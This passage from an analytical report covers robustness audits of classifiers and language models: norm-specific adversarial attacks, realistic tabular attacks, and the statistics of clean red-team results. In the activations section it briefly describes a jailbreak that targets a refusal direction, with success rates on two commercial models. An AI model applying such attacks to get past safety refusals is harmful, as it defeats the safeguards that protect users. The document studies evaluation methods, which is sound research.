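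A better-matched ambiguity set can help, as *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) shows with the Adult income data. The training data gave every education level an equal share, while the test data kept the original shares. Ordinary training reached 8% accuracy in the worst group, and standard distributionally robust training stayed near zero at every setting. Group DRO, which trains on the worst of several named groups, reached 56%, and the paper's extension of Group DRO did better still. But the experimenters created the shift themselves and knew which groups to protect.

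All of this evidence is indirect because these studies use ambiguity sets to train models and do not compare a fixed model's audited worst-case risk with its later error. They do show that the worst case in a set may not resemble the next real shift.

### Attacks that use another distance

An attack may lie outside the audited ball because it spreads its changes differently. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked 30 defended image classifiers under four measures of change. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the changes, $\ell_1$ adds up their sizes, $\ell_2$ is the Euclidean distance, and $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change.

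For each model and norm, they took 1,000 images and searched for the smallest change to each one that caused an error. One set of searches therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case error in an infinite-order Wasserstein ball of any radius. They ranked the models by the area under the whole curve of accuracy against distance. The table gives the ranks of four of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences.

| Norm used in training | Rank, $\ell_0$ | Rank, $\ell_1$ | Rank, $\ell_2$ | Rank, $\ell_\infty$ |
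|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| $\ell_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ together | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the top model under $\ell_\infty$ attacks classified 66.7% of images correctly when each value could change by up to 8/255. It classified only 7.8% correctly under an $\ell_1$ limit, where the changes could total up to 12. These limits aren't equivalent, so the drop doesn't show which attack is stronger. But the $\ell_1$ limit allows large changes to a few values, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit excludes, so the 66.7% figure doesn't indicate how accurate the model will be under the $\ell_1$ limit.

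Some robustness did carry over on ImageNet, where three defences from the same earlier study were among the top four of ten under every norm. The CIFAR-10 results show that an auditor can't assume robustness will carry over.

The ranking of defences also depends on the radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $\ell_2$ radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. All the attacks had full access to the model and used its gradients, so they may miss failures in defences that hide or distort gradients. The study did not test changes of meaning or stickers placed on an object.

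Other work includes some of these broader changes. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. Using new testing software, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from one independent researcher's own tool.

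Auditors can also define a set by a transformation, such as shearing, instead of a pixel distance. Shearing slants an image, which moves many pixels even when the picture still looks much the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attempt to prove that no shear up to a given strength would change a classifier's answer. Of 100 images the classifier had labelled correctly, the proof succeeded for 76 at strength 0.1 but only 4 at strength 0.2. The classifier may still be right on the other 96, because the method had only 20 minutes to find each proof, but an auditor would have no guarantee for them.

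### Realistic and impossible changes to records

An attack on a tabular model can succeed by producing records that could never exist. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) present AURORA, a tool that gives such attacks less weight. They tested it on a tree-based model that detects network intrusions with 99.7% accuracy. The model uses two numerical features and two categorical ones, the network protocol and the connection state.

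They attacked 1,000 test records and counted how many predictions changed. They then discounted results from records that were too far from the originals and added a penalty for invalid categories.

| Untargeted attack | Predictions changed | After the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for images, no constraints | 81.8% | 0.12% |
| The same attack, with its output corrected to valid values | 42.9% | 42.9% |
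| Designed for tables | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can only contain 0 or 1. A properly declared domain would exclude these values, so the 81.8% doesn't measure the model's performance on valid records.

The discounted figure is no better as a measure of robustness. Silva and colleagues combine their results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. In the worst case, the model scores 73 against the unconstrained attacks and 13 against the realistic ones. As with the impossible order sizes, the auditor has to repeat the search inside the domain to find the real failures.

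AURORA's standard of realism is also loose. Replacing one category adds 2 to the distance, and the limit in this study was about 4.03, so an attack could change both the protocol and the connection state without a discount. The corrected image attack had a typical distance of 4, which suggests it often did that. The tool does not check whether such a connection could exist or would still serve the attacker's purpose. Silva and colleagues suggest adding rules about how features depend on one another. The evidence so far covers one model and one dataset. One discounted rate in their results is also higher than the original rate, which their method should not allow.

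### Distances between prompts

The containment test is hard to run on language models because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between prompts. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) describes PromptBench, which tests changes at the level of characters, words, sentences and meaning. A change that is small at one level can be large at another, as with the earlier medical phrases, so passing a test at one level is weak evidence that a model would pass at the others.

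*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares test prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On average, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

Distances between whole distributions were less informative. Kaur used maximum mean discrepancy and a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions along many single directions. The two benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart, and their distances from ordinary traffic were 0.014 to 0.020. A ball around one benchmark that is just wide enough to contain the other would have about the radius needed to contain ordinary traffic, so the auditor can't use the radius to include other harmful requests like these while excluding ordinary ones.

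*Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) builds a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of regression tasks that a language model learns from examples in its prompt. The paper proves that, for a simplified transformer, the largest safe radius grows at least as fast as the square root of one measure of the model's size. Tests on 21 pretrained models qualitatively support this result. But the ball contains changes to numerical tasks, not to prompts in general, so the result does not show that larger models resist harmful prompts better.

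### Embeddings and activations in place of unwritten prompts

Nobody can list every harmful prompt that people might write. One possible substitute is to perturb the model's token embeddings or the activations in its later layers. These are continuous, so an auditor can use gradients to search a ball around them.

Such a ball contains many points that no text produces, because a vocabulary has a finite number of tokens and most points between their embeddings correspond to no token. If the search finds a harmful response at one of these points, the auditor has found a weakness in the network but not a prompt that triggers it.

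If the auditor proves that no point within distance $A$ of a prompt's embeddings produces a harmful response, the proof covers every real prompt whose embeddings lie in that region. It does not cover prompts outside the region, which may include requests in another language or of a different length.

Internal activations can still help an auditor find real text that makes a model fail. Talluri describes an attack by Huang and colleagues that targets a direction in a model's activations associated with refusal and succeeds 90% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo and 76% on GPT-4o. Outsiders can't alter those models' activations, so the attack must have reached them as text. But this result does not show that the size of an activation perturbation predicts how easily someone could write a harmful prompt, so the auditor should confirm each suspected failure with actual text.

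### What a red-team evaluation can prove

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Kaur calculates how much testers can conclude from a clean result, meaning one with no harmful outputs. The same formula gives the chance that a sample misses a rare kind of input. The table gives the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces a clean result, assuming independent prompts.

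| True harm rate | Chance with 520 prompts | Chance with 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57% for prompts drawn in the same way. This result is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of 0.01%.

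Real benchmarks provide less evidence than their size suggests, because many of their prompts are variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 prompts and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts contain about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Skilled testers can learn much more from fewer trials. Suppose a testing campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result, meaning the campaign finds no harm, is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If the campaign instead finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't by itself make a clean result informative. A campaign in which each prompt depends on the last counts as one trial in this calculation, however many prompts it contains. Kaur uses these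 rates as illustrations, and a laboratory would have to estimate its own by running the same campaign on models known to be unsafe or acceptable.

None of these figures puts an upper bound on the harm rate in deployment unless something links the test prompts to the prompts people will send. A model could fail on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up most of its real use.

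An ambiguity set is one way to state such a link. If the deployment distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the test distribution, that radius is added to the upper bound, which rises from 0.57% to 10.57%. But a distance of 0.1 is implausible for ordinary queries, which differ too much from the benchmark prompts. Real attacks may be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur found no large public collection of attacks to compare with them.

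### When a real failure lies outside the set

A harmful shift outside the ball can mean that the auditor chose the wrong set, or that readers took the auditor's claim to be broader than it was. In the five-point example, suppose the auditor used an order-1 radius of 0.2 and the model later received the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The set was wrong if the auditor claimed that the ball covered next year's inputs, but if the auditor claimed only that an average movement of up to 0.2 could not raise the error above 20%, the claim is still true.

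The same applies to the image results. An audit of small pixel changes may be sound evidence about an attacker who can make only those changes, even if it doesn't predict accuracy on new photographs. Taori and colleagues say that adversarial examples remain worth studying as a security problem even if they are unrelated to natural shifts.

A worst-case calculation remains true of its own set even when a real shift falls outside it, so an auditor can always narrow the claim to that set. Doing so only after a failure makes the audit impossible to refute. The report should therefore state in advance which changes the set is meant to contain, and the auditor should count the later shifts that fall outside it. Suppose a radius is meant to cover 95% of yearly changes and two of the next five exceed it. If the claim were true and the years independent, the chance of two or more changes exceeding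 it would be about 2%, so the auditor should withdraw the claim.

The kind of mismatch determines what to change in the ambiguity set. If the inputs moved in the expected way but farther, a larger radius may be enough. The set needs a new ground cost if the distance greatly overstates the size of a change, and it needs to let labels change if the labelling rule changed. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) still describes the design of practically meaningful sets as an open problem. A past shift may indicate the size of the next one but not its direction. In that case, the bounds of Li and colleagues favour distributionally robust training over robust satisficing, because a radius can express a known size directly. Li and colleagues leave applications such as medical imaging and disaster planning to future work.
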